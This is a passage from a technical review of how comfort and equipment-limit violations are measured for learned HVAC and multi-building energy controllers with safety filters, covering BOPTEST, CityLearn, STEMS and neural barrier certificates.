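Violations can also go uncounted if the controller under test chooses the setpoint. If controller B lowers the setpoint to 18.5 °C before it lets the room fall to 17.5 °C, the deviation is only 1 °C and the violation is not counted. The score should use the setpoint the occupants asked for, whatever the controller sends to the thermostat.

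### The scores built into BOPTEST and CityLearn

BOPTEST measures discomfort in Kelvin-hours. According to IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, the score integrates each zone's excursion over the test period, adds up the zones and divides by their number:

D = (1/N) × (sum over N zones of the integral of v over time)

The temperature band is part of the test case. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) gives the heat-pump house a band of 21 to 24 °C in occupied hours and 15 to 30 °C otherwise. Measured against that band, A's violations total 6.0 kelvin-hours and B's total 3.5.

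Two studies of the same BOPTEST house can use different temperature bands. Liebeskind and colleagues replaced the built-in band with one centred on 22.5 °C and drew its half-width at random for each test, between 0.5 and 3 K in occupied hours, so their Kelvin-hours can't be compared with scores on the built-in band. Results also depend on whether a study counts violations around the time the band tightens. In their tests, the house's conventional controller accumulated 59.1 Kelvin-hours, of which 29.3 fell within two hours of a switch between the wide and the narrow band. A study that excluded a two-hour warm-up period would have reported about half the discomfort.

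BOPTEST also scores air quality, as the CO2 concentration above a threshold multiplied by time and averaged over zones. A controller can save energy by bringing in less fresh air, and a temperature score doesn't measure the resulting drop in air quality. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) describes a controller designed for a competition that did not score air quality. To run it in BOPTEST, the researchers had to add a minimum airflow during occupied hours and a control loop that adjusts the outdoor-air damper to hold CO2 at 800 ppm.

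CityLearn's main comfort score is the share of time steps in which the temperature differs from the setpoint by more than a tolerance. The default tolerance is 2 °C in the code published by the Intelligent Environments Lab. The code divides by occupied steps if the user supplies occupant counts and by all steps if not, so two users can get different scores from the same simulation. The code also reports separate rates for rooms that are too cold and too hot, and a version that counts only steps during a power cut.

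CityLearn also reports the average and largest deviations below and above the setpoint. According to the code comments, these cover only steps outside the tolerance, but the calculation includes every deviation, however small. The average is also taken over all steps, including unoccupied ones, whose deviation the code sets to zero. With hourly steps on the invented day, the average cold deviation is 5 × 1.2/24 = 0.25 K for A and 3.5/24 = 0.15 K for B. The smallest cold deviation is almost uninformative because it is zero if the room reaches its setpoint or is unoccupied in even one step.

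| Measure for the invented day | Controller A | Controller B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, occupied hours | 50% | 10% | A |
| Violation rate, all hours | 21% | 4% | A |
| Kelvin-hours outside 20–22 °C | 1.0 | 2.5 | B |
| Worst excursion outside 20–22 °C | 0.2 K | 2.5 K | B |
| Occupied hours more than 2 °C from the setpoint | 0% | 10% | B |
| Kelvin-hours on the BOPTEST house's 21–24 °C band | 6.0 | 3.5 | A |
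| CityLearn's average cold deviation | 0.25 K | 0.15 K | A |

### Average zone and worst zone

A building with many zones needs a rule for combining their violations, and an average can hide a single cold room. If B's cold hour happens in one zone out of ten, BOPTEST's formula gives 0.25 Kelvin-hours per zone on the 20 to 22 °C band. If all ten zones spend five hours at 19.8 °C, it gives 1.0, a worse score even though no room is very cold.

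*One for Many* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a study of how to transfer a learned controller from one building to another, calculates each zone's violation rate and its largest temperature excursion in °C. It reports the average and maximum of each measure across zones, which gives four scores. A controller passes if every zone's violation rate is below 5%.

The table shows the four scores for two learned controllers in a simulated four-zone building with a temperature band of 19 to 24 °C. Both controllers use deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how much reward each action will bring.

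| Controller | Average rate | Worst zone's rate | Average of the zones' largest excursions | Largest excursion anywhere | Every zone below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network per zone | 2.3% | 4.8% | 1.2 °C | 1.6 °C | Yes |
| One network for all zones | 3.1% | 6.4% | 0.9 °C | 1.1 °C | No |

The controller with the larger excursions passes because the pass mark applies only to the violation rate. A limit on the largest excursion, such as 1.5 °C, would reverse the result.

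### The comfort standards behind the bands

Comfort bands come from standards that predict how people will rate a room. The predicted mean vote (PMV) estimates the average rating a large group would give, on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). It depends on air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. BSI's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), the current edition of the standard ISO 7730, covers the calculation. A second formula converts the vote into the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people (PPD):

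PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

Even a perfect vote of zero leaves 5% of people dissatisfied, and a vote of +0.5 or −0.5 leaves about 10%.

EN 16798-1, the European standard for indoor conditions, turns these votes into four categories. Olesen gives the winter temperature ranges for sedentary work in ordinary indoor winter clothing:

| Category | PMV range | Dissatisfied | Winter temperature |
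|---|---|---|---|
| I | −0.2 to +0.2 | under 6% | 21–23 °C |
| II | −0.5 to +0.5 | under 10% | 20–24 °C |
| III | −0.7 to +0.7 | under 15% | 19–25 °C |
| IV | −1.0 to +1.0 | under 25% | 17–25 °C |

Whether the controllers on the invented day break a limit depends on the category. Controller A, at 19.8 °C, is outside category II but inside category III, and controller B, at 17.5 °C, is outside category III but inside category IV. Ranges also depend on the type of room. For bedrooms, REHVA, the European federation of heating and ventilation associations, gives 20 to 25 °C for category II and 18 to 25 °C for category III, so B's cold hour would fall outside both.

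The equivalent US standard, *Standard 55-2020* from the heating and cooling engineering society ASHRAE, aims for conditions that 80% of occupants find acceptable. According to addenda to the 2004 edition, this figure allows for 10% dissatisfaction with overall warmth, based on PMV and PPD, and a further 10% for discomfort in parts of the body, such as cold feet. A controller with no violations of such a band can therefore still leave one person in five uncomfortable.

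Thermostats measure much less than these standards require. Olesen's ranges refer to operative temperature, roughly the average of the air temperature and the temperature of the surrounding surfaces. If the air is at 20.5 °C and the walls and windows average 18.5 °C, the operative temperature is about 19.5 °C. A study that scores air temperature would miss this violation of category II, though an occupant would feel it. EPB Center's *EN 16798-1* also describes the standard's criteria for draughts, floor temperature and the temperature difference between head and foot height, none of which a single wall sensor detects.

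A researcher who calculates PMV in a simulation still has to assume the missing inputs. *ThermoLLM* fixes the humidity, sets clothing by season and treats the surface temperature as equal to the air temperature. Under these assumptions, its PMV violation rate behaves much like a violation rate on a temperature band. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (2012) instead scores temperature alone, which any building with thermostats can record, because most buildings lack the sensors needed for PMV.

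Standards bodies also summarise a season in more than one way. A technical report from ISO (2018) lists hourly criteria, degree-hours and weighted comfort indices, and one from CEN (2019) sets out long-term evaluation methods to accompany EN 16798-1. The invented day can also be scored by weighting each cold hour by the percentage of people dissatisfied. Olesen's categories put dissatisfaction between 10 and 15% during A's five cold hours and between 15 and 25% during B's single cold hour. On this measure, A causes at least twice as much dissatisfaction as B, even though B's room was far colder.

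### Measures of the filter itself

A low violation rate with a filter running doesn't tell the reader whether the policy or the filter kept the room warm. Three further measures separate them. The share of actions changed is

share changed = (steps with |sent action − proposed action| > δ) / (all steps)

The small tolerance δ, for example 0.01 kW, is necessary because an optimiser rarely returns exactly the number it started from. Without it, rounding error could make every step count as a correction. The mean size of the correction is

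mean correction = (sum of |sent action − proposed action|) / (all steps)

The share of actions a filter changes can be misleading on its own because it leaves out the size of the corrections. In the one-room model at 21 °C, with 0 °C outdoors and a policy that proposes no heating for an hour, a filter with gamma = 1 changes three of the four actions, while filters with gamma = 0.5 and gamma = 0.1 change all four. The mean corrections for gamma = 1, 0.5 and 0.1 are 2.1, 2.2 and 3.5 kW. The filter with gamma = 0.5 changes as many actions as the one with gamma = 0.1, but its mean correction is close to that of the filter with gamma = 1.

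In a building with several devices, dividing each of the filter's corrections by the device's rated power puts the corrections on a common scale. A common scale is needed because a 1 kW correction is large for a small heater but trivial for an office chiller. If the filter changes nearly every action by a large amount, it has in effect replaced the policy, and any energy saving comes mostly from the filter. Simulating the policy without the filter shows how much the policy depends on the corrections.

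The remaining measure is the share of steps in which no available action met every limit:

infeasible share = (steps with no solution) / (all steps)

The share of steps at which the filter's problem has no solution is different from the violation rate. In the winter-evening example, the problem had no solution, but the room stayed at 20.16 °C with slack, inside the band. With the open window, the filter found a solution at every step and the room still fell below 20 °C. Comparing the two records helps an engineer find the cause of a violation. If the filter had a solution in the steps before the violation, the likely cause is the model, the forecast or a sensor. If it had none, the equipment was too weak or the limits conflicted.

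### Pooling comfort with equipment limits

Some headline violation rates pool the checks on every limit. Suppose a controller acts every 15 minutes and must respect the comfort band in 40 occupied steps and the battery and grid limits in all 96 steps of the day, for a total of 232 checks. Controller A's five cold hours are 20 violations, or 8.6% of the checks. Another controller keeps the room comfortable but overloads the grid connection for five steps, or 2.2%. By the pooled rate, the overload looks a quarter as serious as a room that is 0.2 °C too cold.

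A pooled rate also depends on how many limits are checked. Adding the heater's rated power, which the heater cannot exceed, as a fourth limit brings the total to 328 checks and lowers A's rate from 8.6% to 6.1%, although nothing in the building has changed.

Pooling can also make a filter appear to enforce limits it doesn't check. Suppose a policy violates the comfort band 20 times and equipment limits 20 times, and a filter that checks only the equipment limits prevents all 20 equipment violations. The pooled result is a 50% reduction in violations, even though all 20 comfort violations remain.

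Su and colleagues describe equipment limits and storage capacities as typically hard constraints, which must hold at every instant. They treat other goals, such as electric-car owners' satisfaction with their charging, as soft constraints, which only need to be approximately met. Comfort is also a soft constraint. For a hard constraint, the useful figures are the number of violations and the size of the largest. A study should therefore report violations of each constraint separately, or at least report comfort separately from equipment.

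### Hourly sampling

The sampling interval affects every measure of violation. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* uses hourly average temperatures. If a room spends half an hour at 19.5 °C and half an hour at 20.7 °C, the average is 20.1 °C, and the record shows no violation of a 20 °C limit, even though the room was below the limit for half the hour and accumulated 0.25 kelvin-hours of violation.

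Hourly readings cause a different error. They miss a cold period from 9:05 to 9:55 but count one from 8:55 to 9:05 as a full hour. Over a long test these errors partly cancel in the violation rate, but the worst measured excursion is always equal to or smaller than the true one. BOPTEST avoids both problems for temperature by integrating the excursion over time.

The sampling interval matters more for electrical limits because power changes much faster than temperature. BOPTEST's peak-demand score uses the highest 15-minute average. If a house draws 7 kW for three minutes and 4 kW for the next twelve, the average is 4.6 kW. On a 5 kW connection, that average is within the limit, although the load was 40% over it for three minutes. A 15-minute average may be fine for a tariff that bills the same way, but it doesn't show that a fuse or cable was safe.

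### Training, testing and the weather

Violations during training affect occupants or equipment when a controller learns in a real building, but not when it learns in a simulator. A study of on-site training therefore needs to report them as well as the violations of the finished policy. An average over all of training describes neither early exploration nor later behaviour well, because it mixes the two.

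Testing a policy on the weather it trained on makes it look better than it is. Apart from tests of transfer between climates, *One for Many* uses August weather for Riverside, California, from a typical-year file. Each training epoch covers one month, so a policy trained for 150 epochs goes through the same August 150 times. The scores also come from August weather and don't cover winter heating. Typical-year files are built from ordinary months, so they tend to leave out the heat waves and cold spells when violations are most likely.

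Liebeskind and colleagues separated the data more carefully. Before training, they set aside ten 14-day periods, using five to choose settings such as the learning rate and keeping the other five for the final results. Training episodes started on other days. The separation matters because the team tried 128 combinations of settings for each algorithm and weight. The best of 128 candidates on a given period wins partly by luck, so its score on that period overstates its performance. All the periods still come from a single year of weather data, so the test doesn't cover an unusually cold year.

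### The baseline for a percentage reduction

Like an energy saving, a percentage reduction in violations depends on the controller chosen for comparison. One of Liebeskind and colleagues' learned policies had 13.1 Kelvin-hours of discomfort in the BOPTEST house, 78% less than the conventional controller but twice as much as a comparable MPC. The percentage also depends on the measure. On the invented day, replacing A with B cuts the occupied-hours violation rate by 80% but raises the Kelvin-hours by 150%.

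A relative reduction also omits the starting level. Cutting violations from 40% to 20% of occupied hours and cutting them from 0.2% to 0.1% are both 50% reductions, but only the first would change how people experience the building. Reporting both absolute figures solves this.

Energy savings should be reported with violation rates, because the easiest way to save energy is to heat or cool less. In *One for Many*, a policy trained for 50 epochs cut energy cost by 31% compared with simple on-off control, but the worst zone was outside the comfort band 60% of the time. After 150 epochs, the saving was 10%, and every zone was outside the band less than 5% of the time, which is the pass mark for acceptable comfort.

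### Random seeds

Training starts from random numbers, so the same algorithm with the same settings produces a different policy each time. A seed fixes the random numbers for one run. If each method is trained with only one seed, a better result may come from a lucky start rather than a better method.

Liebeskind and colleagues trained each configuration with five seeds. The policy's 13.1 Kelvin-hours is the average over these seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.9. The standard error is therefore 5.9/√5 = 2.6, and with five runs a 95% confidence interval extends 2.8 standard errors each way, from about 6 to 20 Kelvin-hours. The other algorithm averaged 14.3, well inside this interval, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A study that reported only its best seed could have shown a large difference in either direction.

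Statistical tests matter in real buildings because weather and occupancy differ from day to day. In one comparison in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*, average comfort differed by 0.35 °F between two controllers, with a p-value of 0.9, so chance alone could easily have produced the difference.

### What zero violations shows

A filter often leads to a result of zero violations, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of independent runs. Suppose each run has the same unknown probability p of at least one violation. The probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The values of p that remain plausible at 95% confidence are those for which this probability is at least 0.05, so the largest is

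p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Clean independent runs | Largest plausible probability of a violation per run | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Five runs without a violation are compatible with a violation in almost half of all future runs. The 500 clean simulations of three rooms by Mazouz and colleagues are much stronger evidence, because they limit the probability of a violation to 0.6% per run, well below the 5% that their certificate allowed. The 0.6% limit applies only to their model of the rooms, with its assumed noise and starting temperatures.

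The runs must be independent, but the time steps within a run are not independent of each other. A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, but the temperature in one is nearly the same as in the next. A building may face only three or four severe cold spells in a winter, and those are the main tests of a heating filter. At 95% confidence, one winter without a violation rules out only a yearly violation risk above 95%.

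Repeating a simulation doesn't add evidence unless something changes between runs. In *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings*, a repeated BOPTEST run gave exactly the same trajectory, as expected with the same weather and controller, so twenty such repeats would count as one run. Training with new seeds tests whether training is reliable, and running the policy in new weather tests whether it is safe, so many runs of one kind don't make up for few of the other.

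### What a study should report

- The limits in force, including the comfort band for occupied and unoccupied hours, and whether the temperature is air or operative temperature.
- The violation rate with its denominator, the Kelvin-hours and the worst excursion, for the average zone and the worst zone.
- Separate figures for comfort, equipment and grid limits.
- The sampling interval and any periods left out, such as warm-up.
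- The share of actions the filter changed, the mean size of the change, and the share of steps with no feasible action.
- Violations during training, if any of it took place on real equipment.
- The weather and dates used for training, tuning and testing.
- Absolute values for the baseline as well as the percentage change, with energy use and violations side by side.
- The number of seeds and independent test runs, the spread between them, and the largest violation probability that a clean record still allows.

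## A barrier-style filter on groups of buildings

STEMS, the multi-building controller of Zhang and colleagues, broke its safety limits 5.6% of the time in simulation, compared with 20.8% for a version trained without its filter. A filter that enforces its limits should leave no violations, but the remaining ones are probably due in part to a comfort limit that is included in the violation rate and that the filter does not check.

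### Eight buildings and their agents

The simulation runs in CityLearn with hourly steps and eight buildings, of which five are residential, two commercial and one mixed-use. Each has a battery, an HVAC system, solar panels and a hot water tank. The weather is from Travis County, Texas, from August 2018 to August 2019, with outdoor temperatures from −7.8 to 42.8 °C, so cooling matters more than heating.

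Zhang and colleagues describe the energy data as coming from real buildings, but Nweye and colleagues describe CityLearn's Travis County dataset as 100 homes with no commercial buildings, covering June to August 2018. Its loads come from simulated building models calibrated against real data. The STEMS team may have extended the dataset, but the STEMS results are best read as a simulation of typical buildings. The training data cover a full year (8,760 hours), so the 12-month evaluation probably repeats weather that the agents had already seen.

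Each building has its own learned agent, which receives measurements from that building and some from neighbouring ones. A graph neural network combines the neighbours' information, giving more weight to buildings that are close by or similar in use. An attention mechanism then picks out the past hours that matter most for the current decision. One network uses the result to propose an action, and another uses it to estimate the future reward. Training took about 45 minutes for eight buildings and 158 minutes for fifteen, on one graphics card.

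The reward combines terms for electricity cost, stable power use, comfort and use of solar energy, none of which adds a penalty for crossing a limit. One of the stability terms, as published, is 0.5 × (1 − load/limit)², where the load is the total for all buildings. This term falls to zero at the grid limit and rises again above it, so a load 20% over the limit earns 0.02 points, while a load exactly at the limit earns none. The cost term still pushes consumption down, but the filter is mainly responsible for enforcing the limits.

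The filter runs during training, and the algorithm stores the corrected action instead of the one the agent proposed. It updates the policy with a policy gradient, which depends on how likely the policy was to choose the stored action. Algorithms that learn only from their own policy's behaviour should store the proposed action, because the policy might almost never choose the corrected one itself. Zhang and colleagues do not test whether storing the corrected action affected their results.

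### Three limits and a one-step check

The filter checks three quantities, where e is a building's net electricity demand, meaning appliances plus HVAC plus battery charging minus solar generation:

- Battery: the state of charge after the next step must lie between a minimum and a maximum.
- Building power: |e| must not exceed the building's maximum.
- Grid load: the sum of max(0, e) over all eight buildings must not exceed the grid maximum.

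Indoor temperature appears in none of them, only in the comfort part of the reward, −0.4 × (T − T_ref)², where T_ref is the temperature the occupants prefer. An agent loses 0.1 points for an hour at half a degree from that temperature and 1.6 points for an hour at two degrees. The evaluation counts discomfort when a room is below 20 °C or above 26 °C, but neither the reward nor the filter uses those limits.

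Because the filter does not account for temperature, its corrections can make rooms uncomfortable. Suppose a building may exchange at most 10 kW with the grid in either direction. On a mild sunny day, its panels produce 13 kW, its appliances use 1 kW and its battery is full. It would export 12 kW, so the filter's smallest correction is to run the air conditioning at 2 kW, even though nobody needs cooling. On a cold evening, the same filter can cut the heating to stay under the power limit, however cold the rooms are.

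For each building, the algorithm passes on the proposed action if it satisfies all the limits. Otherwise it solves a quadratic program for the closest action that does. The program requires h ≥ 0, with no term for the current margin. This is the one-step check that corresponds to gamma = 1, so an agent may use up a battery's whole remaining margin in an hour.

The one-step check is sufficient for the battery, which can always stay idle when its charge is at a limit. It is weaker for the power limits because it does not save energy for later. If an agent empties the battery in the afternoon while electricity is expensive, the filter allows it, and the battery cannot help keep the building's demand under its maximum that evening.

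If the quadratic program has no solution, the algorithm applies an emergency action that depends on which limit is at risk. The paper's examples are stopping battery charging and reducing HVAC power. Both lower a building's demand, but neither is proven to keep the limits satisfied. On the sunny day above, they would increase the export and worsen the violation.

### Violation rates over a year and in extreme weather

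The table shows results for the Texas year, averaged over five training seeds. Cost, emissions and electricity use are relative to rule-based control, which scores 1.00.

| Controller | Cost | Emissions | Electricity use | Time outside 20–26 °C | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13% | 35.1% |
| MPC | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 65% | 33.0% |
| STEMS without the filter | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 14% | 20.8% |
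| STEMS | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 5.6% |

Among the learned controllers compared with STEMS, MADDPG and MARLISA had the lowest violation rates, at 19.7% and 21.4%. Both coordinate several agents but have no explicit safety mechanism. MADDPG had the same cost as STEMS, 0.79, and slightly lower emissions. Without its filter, STEMS has a violation rate between those of MADDPG and MARLISA, so its safety advantage comes mostly from the filter.

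STEMS and rule-based control both left rooms outside the comfort range 13% of the time, the lowest rate in the comparison. The filter made little difference to comfort, which is expected because it ignores temperature.

Violations were more frequent in difficult conditions. Zhang and colleagues simulated heat waves of two to three days with outdoor temperatures above 35 °C, 150% more cooling demand and 20% more solar generation. STEMS had a violation rate of 9.6%, compared with 42.4% for rule-based control. In cold waves below −3 °C, with 180% more heating demand and 15% less battery capacity, the rates were 8.6% and 45.1%. These tests all used the Texas buildings, so they don't show how well the filter works where buildings need more heating than cooling.

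The rule-based rate of 35.1% seems far too high for real equipment, because a building whose wiring was overloaded for a third of the year would soon blow its fuses. CityLearn sets no limit on grid supply outside outages, so the researchers must have chosen this study's power limits themselves, and those limits are probably tighter than any physical limit. Different limits would change every rate in the table and could change the ranking.

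### What the filter costs

The two STEMS rows differ only in whether the filter was present, so comparing them gives the clearest estimate of how much the filter worsened energy performance. With the filter, electricity use was about 1.3% higher (0.80 against 0.79), the bill was also about 1.3% higher, and emissions were 2.5% higher (0.82 against 0.80). Average daily peak demand was unchanged at 0.82.

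The filter removed nearly three-quarters of the violations with only small losses in performance, but these losses are too small to measure well. Each score is rounded to two decimals, so the true difference in electricity use could be anywhere from almost nothing to two points, and the tables give no spread across the five seeds. The filter probably worsened performance by at most a few per cent on this simulator with these limits. Tighter limits would force more corrections and worsen performance further.

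### Two headline claims

An early abstract of the study reported that STEMS cut safety violations from 35.1% to 5.6%, an 84% reduction relative to rule-based control. A later abstract reports a 65% reduction relative to learned baselines. The comparison changed, but the violation rate of STEMS is the same in both. Its reduction relative to each learned baseline is between 72% and 76%, so the 65% figure matches none of them.

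The later headline result is more informative because it uses a stronger baseline. Neither result isolates the filter's effect, because STEMS also differs from the baselines in its neural network and reward. The relevant comparison for the filter alone is with the unfiltered version of STEMS, where the figure falls from 20.8% without the filter to 5.6% with it, a 73% reduction.

The MPC baseline, which had a violation rate of 33.0%, was weak. It used linear thermal models and left rooms outside the comfort range 65% of the time, five times as often as the simple rules did. MPC can include battery and power limits as constraints in its optimisation, and it caused less discomfort than learned policies in the single-house study by Liebeskind and colleagues.

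### Why a guaranteed filter still breaks limits

Zhang and colleagues claim that the filter provides "mathematical safety guarantees under feasible conditions", so by their account violations remain when no available action meets all the limits. They also credit the neural network, because they conclude from removing one component at a time in an ablation study that good features are a prerequisite for satisfying the constraints.

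The second argument fits poorly with the guarantee. The invariance proof works for any policy, so a filter with a correct model and a solvable problem would prevent violations just as well with a worse neural network. In the ablation study it did not:

| Version of STEMS | Time outside 20–26 °C | Violation rate | Violation rate ÷ discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 13% | 5.6% | 0.43 |
| Without attention to past hours | 19% | 8.7% | 0.46 |
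| Without the graph of neighbours | 23% | 9.8% | 0.43 |
| Without either network | 28% | 12.4% | 0.44 |
| Without the filter | 14% | 20.8% | 1.49 |

In the four versions with the filter, the violation rate is always a little under half the discomfort rate. The most likely reason is that the study's definition of a violation includes breaches of "thermal comfort bounds" as well as battery limits and equipment constraints, though it gives no formula for combining them. The filter cannot prevent comfort violations, so a less capable agent would raise both rates together. Only four rounded figures support this inference, however, and a worse agent could also cause more equipment violations.

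If the comfort bounds were the same 20 to 26 °C, the pooled rate of 5.6% cannot be the share of hours in which any limit was broken, because discomfort alone would bring that share to at least 13%. If the study instead averages three rates, for the battery, comfort and equipment, discomfort of 13% would contribute 4.3 points of the 5.6%. The limits the filter does check would contribute only 1.3 points, compared with 16.1 without the filter. On this reading, the filter removed about 92% of the violations it was designed to prevent, and the headline figure understates its effect. Separate rates for each limit would show whether this reading is correct.

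A complete guarantee would not allow even 1.3 points, and the share is probably larger in extreme weather. By the same arithmetic, the battery and equipment account for 4.6 of the 9.6 points in the heat wave. Several features of the design could explain these violations, but the published results do not show which did.

Agents cannot switch off appliances, so a building whose appliances alone draw more than its power limit will exceed that limit once the battery is empty. Timing could add to the problem because, as Nweye and colleagues explain, an action chosen in one hour takes effect in the next in CityLearn. Suppose the limit is 10 kW and the appliances draw 4 kW when the filter checks the load, so it allows 6 kW for cooling and charging. If the appliances draw 6 kW in the following hour, total demand is 12 kW. A filter that checks the current load needs a forecast or some spare capacity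 to prevent this.

The filter's battery model leaves out energy losses, which CityLearn's batteries do have. At 90% efficiency, delivering 2 kWh takes 2.2 kWh out of the battery, so a discharge that the filter calculates will end exactly at the minimum charge ends 0.2 kWh below it. CityLearn has its own minimum charge, which would hide this error if it is the same as the filter's. The cold-wave tests could add another error if the filter kept using the battery's normal capacity after the simulation reduced it by 15%.

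The training algorithm adjusts the "safety constraint parameters" at regular intervals according to the system's performance. If the filter finished training with looser limits than those used to count violations, it would allow some actions that the evaluation marked as unsafe.

The guarantee does not cover steps where the filter finds no solution and takes an emergency action instead. The results do not include the share of steps that needed an emergency action, which would best test the paper's explanation.

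### One grid limit, eight separate filters

The shared grid limit also poses a difficulty because it applies to the buildings' total demand, while the algorithm solves a separate quadratic program for each building in turn, and each program can change only that building's demand. The algorithm does not specify which demand values each program uses for the other seven buildings.

Suppose the grid limit is 40 kW and all eight agents propose to draw 6 kW, a total of 48 kW. One program for the whole group would reduce each building to 5 kW, the smallest correction that meets the limit. Separate programs can fail in two ways:

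- If each program uses the other buildings' demand from the previous hour, say 4 kW each, it calculates 28 + 6 = 34 kW and approves the proposal. All eight proposals pass, and the grid carries 48 kW.
- If each program uses the others' current proposals, the other seven already total 42 kW. Nothing one building does can bring the sum below 40 kW, since the formula gives no credit for exports. Every program is infeasible and all eight buildings take emergency actions, although a cut of 1 kW each would have been enough.

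The former resembles, on a smaller scale, the summer afternoon that motivated STEMS, when every building pre-cools at once. The study's definition of a violation does not explicitly include the grid limit, so it is unclear how much of the 5.6% could come from this source.

Work on discrete systems usually calls safety filters shields. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) proves that local shields together keep the whole system safe if the safety requirement consists of separate requirements, one for each agent. The battery limits and building power limits have this form, but the grid limit does not, because whether 6 kW is safe for one building depends on how much the others draw.

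A simple way to give the grid limit this form is to allot each building a fixed share. With eight buildings at 5 kW each, the total never exceeds 40 kW, provided each building's filter can keep it within its share. The drawback is that fixed shares can leave capacity unused. If one building needs 8 kW while the other seven draw 2 kW each, the total would be only 22 kW, but the first building is still limited to 5 kW.

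*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a less rigid approach. It certifies sets of local obligations, called contracts, each of which guarantees that the shared limit holds if every agent meets its own obligations. The learning algorithm then chooses among the contracts. For the grid, one contract could allow every building 5 kW, and another could allow one building 12 kW and the other seven 4 kW each. Both total 40 kW, so the agents could learn which to use at each time of day without risking an overload. All the buildings would have to switch at the same moment, because a mixture of the two contracts could exceed the limit.

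## Learning the barrier or the thermal model from data

The filters described so far use a model to predict the next state, but many buildings have no model that an engineer would trust. The engineer can instead use measurements to train a neural network as the barrier function, or to fit a model of the building and write the barrier by hand. For a comfort limit, the engineer already knows a starting barrier, such as T − 20, and mainly needs to know how the building responds to heating and cooling. Learning the model provides this more directly than learning the barrier.

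### A barrier learned from three loss terms

A neural barrier certificate is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one number, B. B has the opposite sign to h in the room examples, so it is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The hand-written equivalent for the lower comfort limit is B = 20 − T.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which measures how badly it breaks the three conditions for a barrier certificate. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, trained a policy and a barrier together on such a loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate*, adapted the idea to RL without a model. In its simplest form, the loss adds three averages over recorded data:

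- Initial loss: max(0, B) over the states where the system starts, which should all count as safe.
- Unsafe loss: max(0, −B) over recorded states outside the limits.
- Invariance loss: max(0, B(next state) − (1 − gamma) × B(current state)) over all recorded steps.

The invariance loss is the discrete-time barrier condition with its sign reversed. Suppose B = 20 − T, gamma is 0.5, and the room cools from 20.5 to 19.9875 °C in one record. B rises from −0.5 to 0.0125, but the condition allows at most −0.25, so this record contributes 0.2625 to the loss. The quadratic program corrected the same shortfall with 2.1 kW of heating, but here it only adds to the training loss.

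A network that returns −1 everywhere has no initial loss and no invariance loss, so only the loss on unsafe records penalizes this useless solution. The algorithm therefore needs examples of rooms outside the comfort band, and collecting them in a real building would expose occupants to uncomfortable conditions.

### Training the barrier and the policy together

In 2025, researchers on BOREALIS, an Austrian project on self-learning building controls, applied the method of Yang, Jiang and colleagues to BOPTEST. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy RL algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The reward covered only energy use and cost, while the barrier accounted for comfort.

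In each round of training, the policy controls the simulated building while the algorithm records the results. The algorithm updates the barrier network to reduce its three losses, and then the policy to increase its reward minus a weighted invariance loss. Because the records come from the policy before this update, the algorithm reweights them by how likely the updated policy is to choose the same actions.

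A diagram caption in the study describes the barrier as amending actions, but the published equations include no quadratic program or other step that corrects an action at run time. The method also has no model to predict the result of a proposed action, so it could not test the action against the barrier beforehand. The learned barrier is a penalty, which the policy can still incur in exchange for reward. Its one advantage over an ordinary comfort penalty is that it can penalize the policy for approaching the limit too fast, before the room is uncomfortable.

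The first five experiments used the BOPTEST heat-pump house, with a comfort band of 18 to 21 °C. The policy chose one of 12 heat-pump levels, usually every half hour. With two-day training episodes, the policy took 188 simulated days to learn, or 150 if the researchers first trained the barrier alone for 20 episodes. The trained barrier was negative only within the comfort band.

That result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had used the same band to label states as unsafe. In these experiments, the network recovered thresholds they had set, although they present the method as finding comfort limits without manual thresholds.

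The barrier also has too few inputs to describe the true safe set. The house has floor heating, but the barrier's only input is the zone temperature in four of the five house experiments, and the fifth adds only occupancy. In the earlier floor-heating example, a room at 20.2 °C cools to 19.28 °C if the slab is at 22 °C, whatever the heater does, but a warm slab would keep it in the band. A function of room temperature alone gives both cases the same value.

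### Comfort and energy by season

The final comparison used BOPTEST's five-zone office in Chicago, which has 1,655 m² of floor area. The controllers set the heating and cooling setpoints of the core zone, which had to stay between 18 and 24 °C. The researchers tested three controllers on episodes from each season: PPO with the learned barrier, PPO with an ordinary discomfort penalty in its reward, and a rule-based controller with fixed setpoints. The table gives medians.

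| Season | Comfort: barrier | Comfort: PPO, no barrier | Comfort: rules | Energy: barrier | Energy: PPO, no barrier | Energy: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.31 |
| Spring | 99.9% | 71.1% | 97.8% | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| Summer | 58.1% | 25.0% | 89.3% | 3.82 | 3.45 | 3.28 |
| Autumn | 99.6% | 85.6% | 100% | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.29 |

Comfort is the share of time inside the band, and energy is in kWh per square metre.

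The barrier policy kept the zone comfortable more often than the penalty policy in every season except winter, when all three controllers kept it comfortable the whole time. The size of the gain depends on the penalty weight, which the researchers took from earlier work. A heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap.

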